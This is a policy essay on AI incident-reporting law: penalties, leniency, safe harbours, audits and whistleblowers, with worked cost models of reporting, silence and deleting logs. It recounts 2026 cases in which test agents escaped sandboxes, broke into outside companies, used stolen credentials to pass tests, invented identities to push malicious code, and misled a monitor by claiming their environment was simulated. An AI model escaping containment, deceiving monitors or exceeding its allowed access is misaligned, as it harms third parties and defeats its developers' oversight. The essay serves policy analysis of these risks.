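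The FRONTIER Act would replace the state rules in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 with federal ones, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. The bill is still a long way from passing. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and it went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, with no action listed since (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). One sponsor wanted a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

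### A million dollars against revenue

California's legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, among other changes meant to address opponents' objections. A company just large enough to face the penalty earns $1 million in about 18 hours.

Bigger developers earn that amount much faster. OpenAI put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and it has probably grown a good deal since. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported just over $400 billion in revenue for 2025.

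| Annual revenue | Time taken to earn $1 million | 30 days at $1 million a day, as a share of revenue | Highest fine under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 18 hours | 6% | €15 million |
| $20 billion | 26 minutes | 0.15% | $600 million |
| $400 billion | 79 seconds | 0.0075% | $12 billion |

A fine that is tiny next to a company's revenue can still work if obeying the law costs little. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, so a $1 million fine is probably enough to get a large company to do it on schedule. Reporting a dangerous incident can cost a company much more.

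### Silence, hiding or a report

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer with $20 billion in revenue discovers an incident that it must report. Reporting it costs $10 million in legal work, engineers' time and worried customers. If the developer says nothing, there is a 30% chance that an employee or a victim exposes the incident and the authority collects the full penalty. Spending $5 million to hide the incident, by deleting logs and moving the few people who know to other teams, would cut that chance to 5%.

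The table applies them to California's cap, the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty if the authority takes 200 days to find out, and the European maximum.

| Penalty for not reporting | Full penalty | Average cost of silence | Average cost of hiding | Cost of reporting | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million once | $1 million | $0.3 million | $5.05 million | $10 million | Silence |
| $1 million a day | $200 million | $60 million | $15 million | $10 million | Report |
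| 3% of turnover | $600 million | $180 million | $35 million | $10 million | Report |

Under the earlier condition, hiding beats plain silence when (p − q)F is greater than c. Here p − q is 25% and c is $5 million, so deleting logs becomes cheaper than plain silence once the penalty passes $20 million. California's cap is far below that, so it gives this developer no reason to destroy evidence. But it also gives the developer almost no reason to report, since silence costs only $300,000 on average. The original $10 million cap wouldn't have persuaded it to report, because silence would still have cost only $3 million on average.

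The two larger penalties would lead the developer to report the incident, as long as reporting costs little enough. If reporting would lose the developer a large contract, bringing the total cost to $50 million, it would not report under any of the three laws. It would keep the logs under California's law but delete them under the other two, leaving less evidence for any later investigation.

A developer that reports on time avoids the penalty for not reporting, but it can still be fined for what the report reveals. This matters most in Europe, where a safety failure can also bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover. If the developer thinks reporting carries more than about a 4% chance of the maximum fine, hiding becomes cheaper. In California, what a report reveals can add at most $1 million in fines.

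The daily penalty has a different weakness. It strongly favours a prompt report, but the penalty for a late one grows every day. If the authority charged the full $1 million per day, a report five days late would cost the developer $15 million, as much as hiding does on average. Since the deadline is 72 hours, a developer that spent ten days debating whether to report would already be seven days late and would do better to hide. The $1 million is a maximum, so the authority could charge a late reporter much less, but the bill doesn't require it to.

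These conclusions depend heavily on the 30% chance of exposure. If the chance were 1%, silence would cost an average of $2 million under the daily penalty and $6 million under the European one, and the developer would say nothing in either case. Incidents inside a company can easily be that well hidden. They are most likely to come out when an employee speaks up, and SB 53 protects staff who report dangers or violations, though legislators removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed.

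The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would raise the chance of exposure in another way, by requiring the largest developers to give a licensed outside assessor access to their records and staff. The assessor would report to the government at least every six months. This might matter more than the size of the fine. Raising the chance of exposure from 1% to 10% increases the average cost of silence under the daily penalty from $2 million to $20 million, so the developer reports. If it could fool the assessor, though, it would go back to comparing $15 million with $10 million.

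### Incidents that nobody has to report

A developer can also lawfully keep an incident to itself if the incident doesn't fit the legal definition. Larger penalties wouldn't change this, because none would apply.

All three state laws define a critical safety incident as any of four events. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

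If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody had yet been hurt, these laws would not require its developer to tell the state. California's bill was originally broader, but legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, and the authorities will usually already know about incidents that have killed people.

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much the definition can leave out. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed-off test environment and broke in. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the breach. Nobody died, so only the fourth category could apply, and the incident would have to meet every part of it.

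The agents got round restrictions and used stolen information to pass a test, which might count as deceiving OpenAI. But they might also have used every method they could find without trying to hide any of them. The second condition is easier to meet, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a materially greater risk of catastrophe, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena point out that an authority often can't judge whether a model was deceptive, or how much the risk has grown, until it has the details that a report is supposed to provide.

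Doubt about which incidents must be reported also weakens the penalty. If OpenAI's lawyers had thought there was a 20% chance that a court would call such an incident reportable, the expected penalty for not reporting it under California's cap would have fallen from $300,000 to $60,000. OpenAI did publish an account of the breach, five days after Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. A company whose agents had broken into a less watchful victim might have faced no such pressure to disclose.

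The EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when no one is injured, but the AI Act also has a gap. According to Kodama and Chen's guide, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. Companies often test their strongest models with the fewest safeguards before release, so the exemption could cover some of the riskiest work.

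The federal bills would widen the definition of a reportable incident. The FRONTIER Act counts theft of weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, though it doesn't define "loss of control". The reporting period would start when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so delaying an internal investigation would postpone the deadline less than it does in California, where the 15 days run from discovery. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is broader still, covering attempts to evade human oversight or gain unauthorised access, and near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious. But a wide definition can swamp officials with minor reports, and each new category adds something a developer can be fined for not reporting.

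### A reason not to look

Some reporting duties apply only if a developer has assessed its own risks. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies have an incentive to skip it or do it badly.

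Suppose a $1 million test has a 10% chance of finding something that would cost the developer $20 million to report. Running the test costs $3 million on average, and skipping it costs nothing unless a rule requires it. This leaves out what the developer gains by learning about the danger before it causes harm, which may well be worth more than $3 million. But the public gets part of that benefit, while the company pays the whole cost.

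California partly addresses this, because a large developer's framework must explain how it assesses risks from internal use, and ignoring the framework is a violation. But if skipping a promised test carries a 30% chance of a $1 million fine, the developer still saves $2.7 million on average by skipping it. It can also lower its risk of fines by promising less. The law makes a developer's commitments binding but doesn't prescribe them, so a careful company that writes a detailed framework risks more fines than a rival that writes a vague one. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the advantage of writing a vague framework by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements.

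Arnold and Llerena also suggest minimum standards and routine reports on unreleased models. Because the reports are routine, sending one doesn't signal that anything has gone wrong. They would let companies submit some reports in anonymous or combined form.

### One ceiling for very different violations

SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own framework, fails to report an incident, or violates its framework. A company that lies to the public about a dangerous model therefore faces the same maximum as one that posts a document late.

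The law tells courts to set the amount by the severity of the violation, and each violation counts separately, so a developer that breaches its framework and then lies about it can pay up to $2 million. This provides some marginal deterrence, unlike the punishment for Stigler's thief, who would lose a hand whatever he took, but not much. If a lie has a 5% chance of coming out, an extra $1 million adds only $50,000 to its expected cost, which is too little to matter to a company that fears losing a contract over the truth.

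The maximum total penalty is also unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day, so an attorney general might count several violations in one day. That reading could make the state laws harsher than an earlier draft of the federal bill, which capped penalties at $1 million per violation per day. But no court has settled how to count violations, so a developer deciding whether to come forward can't rely on any particular count.

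The FRONTIER Act varies its penalties more, but oddly sets the same maximum for failing to report an incident as for breaching a framework. Both would cost a developer up to $1 million a day, as would knowingly making a false statement in a public report on a model. Operating without registering would cost $10,000 a day. The heaviest penalties would be for breaching an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue to suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe. A breach would cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order would face up to ten years in prison.

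The daily penalty for hiding the facts that would lead to such an order would be only a tenth of the penalty for disobeying it. Suppose the Secretary orders a 45-day suspension, the longest a first order can last, of a model that brings in a tenth of the developer's $20 billion annual revenue. The developer would lose about $250 million in sales. If reporting an incident carries a 10% chance of this suspension, the average cost of reporting rises from $10 million to about $35 million, which is more than the $15 million cost of hiding it. The bill's penalty for disobeying the order is probably high enough for a company of this size, which would pay $10 million a day to keep about $5.5 million in daily sales, but the penalty for hiding the incident is too low in this example.

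Other federal law covers some of this. Sullivan was convicted of obstructing an investigation in the Uber breach case, and prosecutors could presumably bring a similar charge against an AI executive who misled an agency. But the FTC was already investigating Uber when Sullivan acted, and if a developer has never told the government anything, there may be no investigation to obstruct.

### Customers, contracts and permission to operate

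For the largest developers, statutory fines are probably smaller than the other losses they risk. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and then decided not to release its newest one because of safety concerns. Florida also asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If such a pause cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 1% of its sales for a month, it would lose about $17 million, or 17 times California's maximum fine.

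Losses like these can make a weak penalty work. Suppose exposure would cost the developer in the earlier example $100 million in lost customers on top of the $1 million fine. On average, staying silent would now cost it about $30 million, hiding the evidence about $10.05 million, and reporting $10 million, so it would report. The margin is small because the prospect of losing customers also gives it a reason to delete the logs.

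The result depends on the report staying private. If customers heard about every report and reacted just as badly, reporting would cost $110 million and the developer would hide the incident. California's decision to exempt incident reports from its public records law therefore probably encourages reporting more than its $1 million penalty does. The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It tells officials to limit access to incident reports, but its explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only material from outside assessors' reviews.

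When incident reports are confidential, customers can't use them to reward careful developers or avoid careless ones. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents. Customers can then punish developers only for incidents that become public in other ways, and these are not always the most dangerous.

The threat of losing permission to operate can also encourage a company to hide its mistakes. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* story in which OpenAI staff raised concerns about how loosely the company supervised its model tests, and executives brushed the concerns aside to avoid delaying releases. If that is right, the executives already cared more about delay than about any fine a regulator could impose. A state or federal power to stop a release is then the strongest deterrent available, but it also gives developers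 the strongest reason to keep an incident quiet.

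## Would leniency make frontier developers report more, or let them off?

Between July and September 2026, four of the largest AI developers confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The breaches injured nobody, and US state reporting laws arguably did not cover them, so the companies mostly decided for themselves when to disclose them. How authorities have treated the companies since is the best evidence so far of what a frontier developer can expect after admitting a breach.

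### Who spoke first

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had got into its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were responsible. According to its fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July started an investigation, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company went public on 21 July. OpenAI therefore seems to have disclosed its role within about a day of discovering it. But in late May one internal team had seen an agent accessing the internet without permission, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

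OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff found three break-ins on 24 July, started contacting the victims on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed.

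Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after journalists had the story. Meta issued its statement on 5 August, the day The Information reported the breach (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Kerns reported in September that Google had confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* story about its models hacking three companies in May (*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). TechSpot accuses Google of keeping quiet for months in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), but whether that is fair depends on when Google found out.

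| Developer | What outsiders already knew | When the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The victim had published the attack but could not name the attacker | 21 July, a day after making the connection |
| Anthropic, first three break-ins | Two victims had noticed nothing | 30 July, six days after finding them |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | No earlier public account | 9 September, after finding it in August |
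| Meta | A news outlet had published the story | 5 August, the same day |
| Google | A newspaper had published the story | September, about four months after the break-ins |

Only Anthropic's disclosures resemble those of a lawyer who finds an invented case before anybody else does. Meta and Google could earn at most a candour discount, a reduced penalty for admitting what others have already found. OpenAI's disclosure falls in between, because the attack was already public but only OpenAI knew who was responsible. OpenAI also volunteered more than Hugging Face had published, adding on 28 July that the models had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services.

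Even Anthropic had some reason to fear exposure, because a secret involving a supplier and three of its customers is hard to keep. Irregular, an outside firm, had run the tests that went wrong at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and it told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

These cases don't show how many developers stayed silent. In *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of the break-ins, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) warn that the record contains only what companies disclosed or somebody observed. If a developer searched its files as Anthropic did, found a break-in and published nothing, the case would be missing from the table.

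### Two readings of Europe's response

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic had given it documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

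Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

This could teach developers with an undiscovered break-in that disclosing it is a mistake. Anthropic told victims who had not noticed their break-ins, and it now reportedly faces the same procedure as OpenAI, whose victim had already gone public. Bloomberg's report did not name Meta or Google, which had only confirmed what journalists found. Arnold and Llerena had predicted in July that companies offering information voluntarily would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

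That reading may be too harsh on the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world but did not name them, so Meta and Google may have received requests too. Answering questions also costs a large company far less than a fine.

The opposite worry is that developers could use a blog post to end an inquiry. If the AI Office had accepted the voluntary documents and closed the file, any developer could do this by publishing its own version of events, and first versions leave things out. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, described growing calls for the company to explain how its models had escaped. OpenAI published a technical report in late August, alongside work by two outside organisations, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI,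 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found gaps in what the company had disclosed.

A developer's first account of an incident can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic said its break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. By September, it had concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting considerable evidence that their targets were real. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" earlier and blamed its wish to disclose quickly. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but an authority that had relied on the July account would have misunderstood what went wrong.

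The authority can address both worries by investigating a company that came forward as thoroughly as any other, and then penalizing it less. The AI Office can still do this. Developers will probably compare how it treats Anthropic, which disclosed break-ins that nobody had reported, with how it treats OpenAI, which disclosed its part in a break-in that the victim had already announced. If it treats them the same, a developer with an unnoticed break-in will learn that it loses nothing by waiting.

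But the Commission may have no penalty to reduce. Legal experts argued in October that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond the law's reach, though Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption holds, a promise of leniency from European fines would not matter to a developer in this position. It would worry instead about publicity, lawsuits and delay. In August OpenAI said its largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold and described the delays to its research as costly.

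### When a discount changes the decision

The invented developer from earlier has $20 billion in revenue, faces a maximum European fine of $600 million and would have $10 million in costs if it reported. Suppose that, after watching the Commission, it thinks it has a 10% chance of getting the maximum fine if it reports. Reporting would then cost it $70 million on average, or $10 million if the authority promised not to fine anyone who reports. For now, the table leaves out the option of destroying evidence.

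| Chance that silence ends in exposure | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting, no leniency | Cost of reporting, full leniency | Effect of leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6 million | $70 million | $10 million | None, since silence is still cheaper |
| 5% | $30 million | $70 million | $10 million | The developer reports |
| 20% | $120 million | $70 million | $10 million | It would have reported anyway, and saves $60 million |

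Full leniency changes whether a developer reports only if the chance of exposure is between about 1.7% and 11.7%. Leniency has no effect below that range, and above it developers would report anyway, so the authority gives up fines without learning anything extra.

Full leniency also gives a developer less reason to prevent break-ins. Suppose a $4 million improvement to its test environment would cut its yearly chance of a break-in from 20% to 10%. In the last row of the table, the improvement saves $7 million a year on average without leniency but only $1 million with it, so it no longer pays for itself.

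A partial discount would do less damage. The developer with a 5% chance of exposure would report if the maximum fine for those who report were below $200 million, a third of the full amount. If the developer with a 20% chance could cut it to 5% by spending $5 million on deleting logs, hiding would cost it $35 million on average. It would then also report only with a discount, and the same one would be enough.

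The 2026 break-ins suggest that the chance of exposure can be low. Two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, and the January break-in stayed undiscovered until August. With a chance that low, leniency alone might not persuade a developer to come forward. Yet Anthropic came forward without any promise of leniency. It may have expected exposure, or it may have valued a reputation for safety more than this calculation assumes. A scheme based only on Anthropic's example would run the risk that other companies behave differently.

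### Safe harbours, and who pays the victim

A safe harbour would write the discount into law by barring or limiting liability for developers that report in time. Noam Kolt and colleagues are among the researchers associated with the idea. Their *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes how developers might share safety-critical information.

The hardest question in drafting a leniency rule is whether it should cover victims' claims. Suppose a developer's models broke into a company that has a 10% chance of ever finding out. If the developer reports the break-in, the company will claim $5 million. If it stays silent, it will pay an average of $500,000 plus a tenth of any fine for silence. So even if reporting brings no fine, the developer will report only if the fine for silence is more than $45 million, and California's maximum is $1 million.

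A safe harbour that also barred the claim would remove the obstacle, but it would leave an innocent company to pay for someone else's test. Legislators could instead bar only punitive damages, much as US law spares the first cartel member to confess from triple damages. That would help only where the developer feared punitive damages in particular. The developer's insurer could also pay the claim, but a fully insured company has less reason to prevent the next break-in.

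Legislators would also have to decide what a developer must do to qualify for leniency. An authority can easily check what happened after the problem was discovered, such as how quickly the developer told the victims and whether it kept its logs. Requiring developers to have taken care beforehand would protect the public better, but it would bring back the dispute over whether they were careful enough, which a safe harbour is supposed to settle.

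Both of the main 2026 cases could fail such a test. Anthropic accepts that it would have helped to check every route to the internet before its hacking tests and to watch the logs as they ran. OpenAI had monitoring software for much of its other work but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A simple, checkable condition, such as having monitoring switched on during every hacking test, might be a workable compromise.

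Early reports need some protection for honest mistakes too. When fast reporting would interfere with the repair, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers file a bare notice first and a full report once they have dealt with the incident. A safe harbour could cover errors in the notice if the developer corrects them promptly. But companies might file vague notices to secure their protection and then take months to provide the details.

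### Reports that prosecutors cannot use

Germany gives breach notices use immunity. This protection would work differently for AI developers, because their own logs often hold nearly all the evidence of an internal incident.

Protecting only the report itself would do little for a developer, because investigators could use the report to identify exactly which logs to demand. Extending the protection to everything they found by following up on the report would come close to full immunity.

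A broad rule would protect a developer more if others knew less about its violation. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack on it, so an authority could have built much of a case against OpenAI without information from the company. Anthropic's break-ins had gone unnoticed, so without the company's help an authority would have had almost no evidence. The rule would therefore give the most protection to the violators least likely to be caught, as it should under Kaplow and Shavell's theory, and nobody would have to estimate the chance of detection.

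The public might not accept leniency after a serious incident, particularly if the developer had been reckless. To limit the damage, the rules could bar officials from using a report to punish a developer but let them use it to prevent harm. If a report showed that a dangerous test was still running, for example, officials could order the company to stop it. But the developer may fear a stop order more than a fine, so this sensible exception would restore some of its reason to stay silent.

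### Confidential, pooled and third-party reports

The 2026 break-ins make a good case for sharing information about mistakes. Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, the earliest in January, and models from Google and Meta later got onto the internet in tests run by the same firm. If someone had noticed the January break-in at the time and warned the other developers, some of the later incidents might not have happened. Similarly, pilots at other airlines never heard about a United crew's near miss in 1974. Irregular told Reuters it was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely.

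Arnold and Llerena suggest anonymous, combined reports, which would protect a company by hiding it among many others. But only a handful of developers train the most capable models. If a report described agents exchanging messages through a package repository, as OpenAI's did, people in the industry would probably guess whose agents they were. A report vague enough to protect the company would give other developers little to act on.

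Secrecy also keeps outside experts from helping. Arnold and Llerena credit such experts, including employees of rival companies, with asking many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach, which they could do because the facts were public. It would be reasonable to pool near misses but publish any incident that reached somebody else's systems, since the owners of those systems need to know anyway.

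Gailmard and colleagues propose adverse event reporting, similar to the way drug regulators collect accounts of side effects. This could bring in reports from people other than the developer, such as victims, security firms and the operators of public software repositories, who each see part of an incident. Hugging Face could describe the attack on 16 July but could not say whose models were involved, and OpenAI did not make the connection until four days later. An office that received reports from both sides might connect them sooner, or connect them when a developer preferred not to.

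Outsiders can report only what reaches them, though. If a model deceives its developer during an internal test and never touches another company's systems, only people inside the developer will see it. A wider system would also bring the excess of poor reports that Gailmard and colleagues warn about, many of them probably complaints about ordinary chatbot errors.

### Charging more for silence

A concealment premium would avoid forgiving anyone, but it would have to be very large to work alone. The developer with a 5% chance of exposure pays $70 million on average if it reports and $30 million if it doesn't, so the premium would have to exceed $800 million, on top of the $600 million fine. If a discount lowered the maximum fine for those who report to $400 million, a premium of just over $400 million would be enough.

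It is also hard to decide when a company has hidden something. A team at OpenAI saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI attributes this to weak procedures for passing on warnings. If the law counted a company as knowing whatever any employee knew, the extra penalty for concealment would fall on companies that communicated badly as well as those that were deceitful, and companies would have a reason to watch their models less closely. If only the executives' knowledge counted, companies would have a reason not to tell executives about problems.

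A better trigger for the premium might be a failure to pass the warning on. The law could require each developer to say in advance who must be told about which kinds of event, and apply the premium only to people who deliberately break that rule. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about when staff must raise concerns and who can stop a test. A company could still write loose rules to avoid the premium, unless the authority sets minimum requirements.

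### The people who know

If no victim has noticed an incident, employees are the people most likely to reveal it, so a dispute at OpenAI is directly relevant to the chance of exposure. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

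The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. METR, an AI testing organisation, was one of the two outside organisations that examined the Hugging Face breach. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

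Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right. A developer does have secrets worth protecting, such as unfixed security flaws, and a careless disclosure could do harm. But other employees will act on what they believe happened, even if they are wrong.

Suppose 20 people at a developer know about an incident and each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one of them does is about 33%. If a dismissal halves each person's willingness to speak, that chance falls to about 18%, and with a $600 million fine, the average cost of silence falls from roughly $200 million to $109 million. If the developer instead told only five people, each with a 2% chance of speaking, the chance would be about 10%, but fewer people would be available to fix the problem.

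Whistleblower protection laws like California's aim to stop the first kind of fall, while rewards aim to raise the 2%. A reward of 30% of the fine, the highest share in the US antitrust programme, would be at most $300,000 for a single violation in California, which may not make up for losing a job at a leading developer. The same share of a $600 million fine would be $180 million. That much money could tempt an employee to let a problem grow before reporting it, and would give the company a strong reason to tell as few people as possible about problems.

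An easier step would be to settle in advance whom employees may talk to. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information with the reviewers. A law could let staff at every large developer do the same with approved auditors and officials, so that a researcher would not have to guess whether a conversation breaks company policy. The auditors would then hold secrets from several rival companies, so they would need very good security.

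### Audits that find what the company missed

Audits can uncover incidents that a developer does not know about, which leniency cannot do. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while assembling records to give to METR, before the review had begun. It then widened its search from about 141,000 test records to roughly 481 million, using software to pick out 9.2 million for an AI model to examine more closely. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

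Random spot checks would not have been enough to reliably find the first three break-ins. These occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched. An auditor who drew 10,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 36% chance of including any of the six.

Auditors therefore need software to do most of the reading, but a model's reasoning can mislead that software. When Anthropic tried one kind of monitor on its worst incident, the monitor missed it because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Penalties in training can make the problem worse. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. A developer that trains its models this way may lose evidence that auditors need.

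The 2026 reviews also depended on the companies' consent. Anthropic gave METR wide access for eight weeks, and both must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs. A company with something to hide would not sign such an agreement. If the FRONTIER Act passes, that company would have to accept outside assessors.

Government testing offers a partial check in the meantime. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran agents built on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access deliberately enabled. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including inventing identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Officials can learn from such tests how a model tends to behave, but they have to find out separately what has happened inside the companies.

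### Where the comparisons fail

Courts see hundreds of false citations a year and can adjust their penalties as they learn. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so each decision about one of them will matter much more. Castel's $5,000 fine seems to have set expectations for lawyers, and the first European decision could do the same for AI developers. But because there are so few large developers, an authority could inspect every one of them every year, which no court could do with lawyers.

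Serious incidents are also rare, so an authority will struggle to tell whether its leniency programme works. If five developers each have one serious incident every two years and report half of them, the authority receives 1.25 reports a year on average. If leniency led them to report every incident, the average would be 2.5. Chance could easily produce a difference that large from one year to the next.

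The worst incidents at frontier developers could be catastrophes of the kind that state AI laws are meant to prevent, far more harmful than a false citation in court or a data breach that exposes millions of people. If a developer could not pay for the damage, the threat of a fine would not fully deter it, and reducing the fine afterwards would come too late to prevent the harm. Leniency is most useful before serious harm occurs, such as when a model gets onto the internet but stops, or when someone halts a test in time. The aviation scheme similarly does not protect reports of accidents.

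Developers are often more like the lawyer with an old, unchecked brief than a cartel that knows what it has done. A leniency rule for them has to reward searching for mistakes as well as reporting them. If a regulator counted Anthropic's fourth break-in against it, as the Mississippi judge did with the errors that a local lawyer's audit uncovered, the next developer would have a good reason not to search 481 million records.

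Cartel members race to report first, but frontier developers mostly lack that incentive because each usually acts alone. In 2026, reporting first may even have been a disadvantage. OpenAI's announcement led to days of demands for more detail, whereas Meta could describe its own breach two weeks later as similar to ones already reported. A developer that expects this has a reason to wait for another to report first.

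Where developers share a testing service, an authority could offer its best terms to the first company to report a fault in it and smaller discounts to those that follow. That would have given Irregular's customers a reason to report quickly, and the others would have heard about the open internet connection sooner. But a company can't report a fault until it notices it, and Anthropic took more than six months to notice its first break-in.
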